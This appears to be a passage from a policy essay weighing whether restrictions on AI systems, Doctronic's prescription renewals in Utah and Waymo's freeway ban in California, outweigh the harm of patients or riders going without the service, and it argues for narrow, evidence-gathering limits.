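The strongest case against long restrictions is that patients may be worse off without the AI system. The May memorandum from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites estimates that Americans' failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year and costs $100–300 billion. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. New patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment, whereas an AI system could renew a prescription in minutes.

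According to the same memorandum, doctors often approve ordinary prescription renewals from a queue with little review of recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency supply of up to 30 days or the last quantity dispensed without asking the prescriber. If regulators hold an AI system to a much higher standard, some patients may go without medicine it would have renewed correctly.

But these figures don't show how many people Doctronic would help. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of missed medication to difficulty getting prescriptions, but that share includes people who can't afford the drugs, and a chatbot may not help them. The state's spring update reported no robust evidence of benefits yet. The memorandum also acknowledges that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic renews prescriptions for.

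Under full approval, the first phase, patients still get their renewals after a doctor has checked them. They may wait longer, and the company has to pay the doctors, but neither is nearly as harmful as leaving patients without medicine. To justify ending full approval early, Doctronic would need to show how many patients miss their medicine because of the doctor's check, and how many of the 22 to 65 questioned renewals per 1,000 requests could hurt someone.

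The objection is stronger against a ban, such as the one on Waymo's freeway driving in California. If Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes is right, its cars would have five serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. Keeping the cars off the road altogether would then cause 95 extra crashes. Keeping them out of only the riskiest 2% of driving would cause about two extra crashes, if the cars had the same advantage there.

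That advantage may not hold near road workers, which is a reason to keep the restriction narrow and to collect evidence about the excluded situations in cars with safety drivers. A company can also shorten the restriction by seeking out those situations. Cars with safety drivers could pass 300 work zones in a few weeks if the company sent them there, but might take months to pass that many on ordinary trips.
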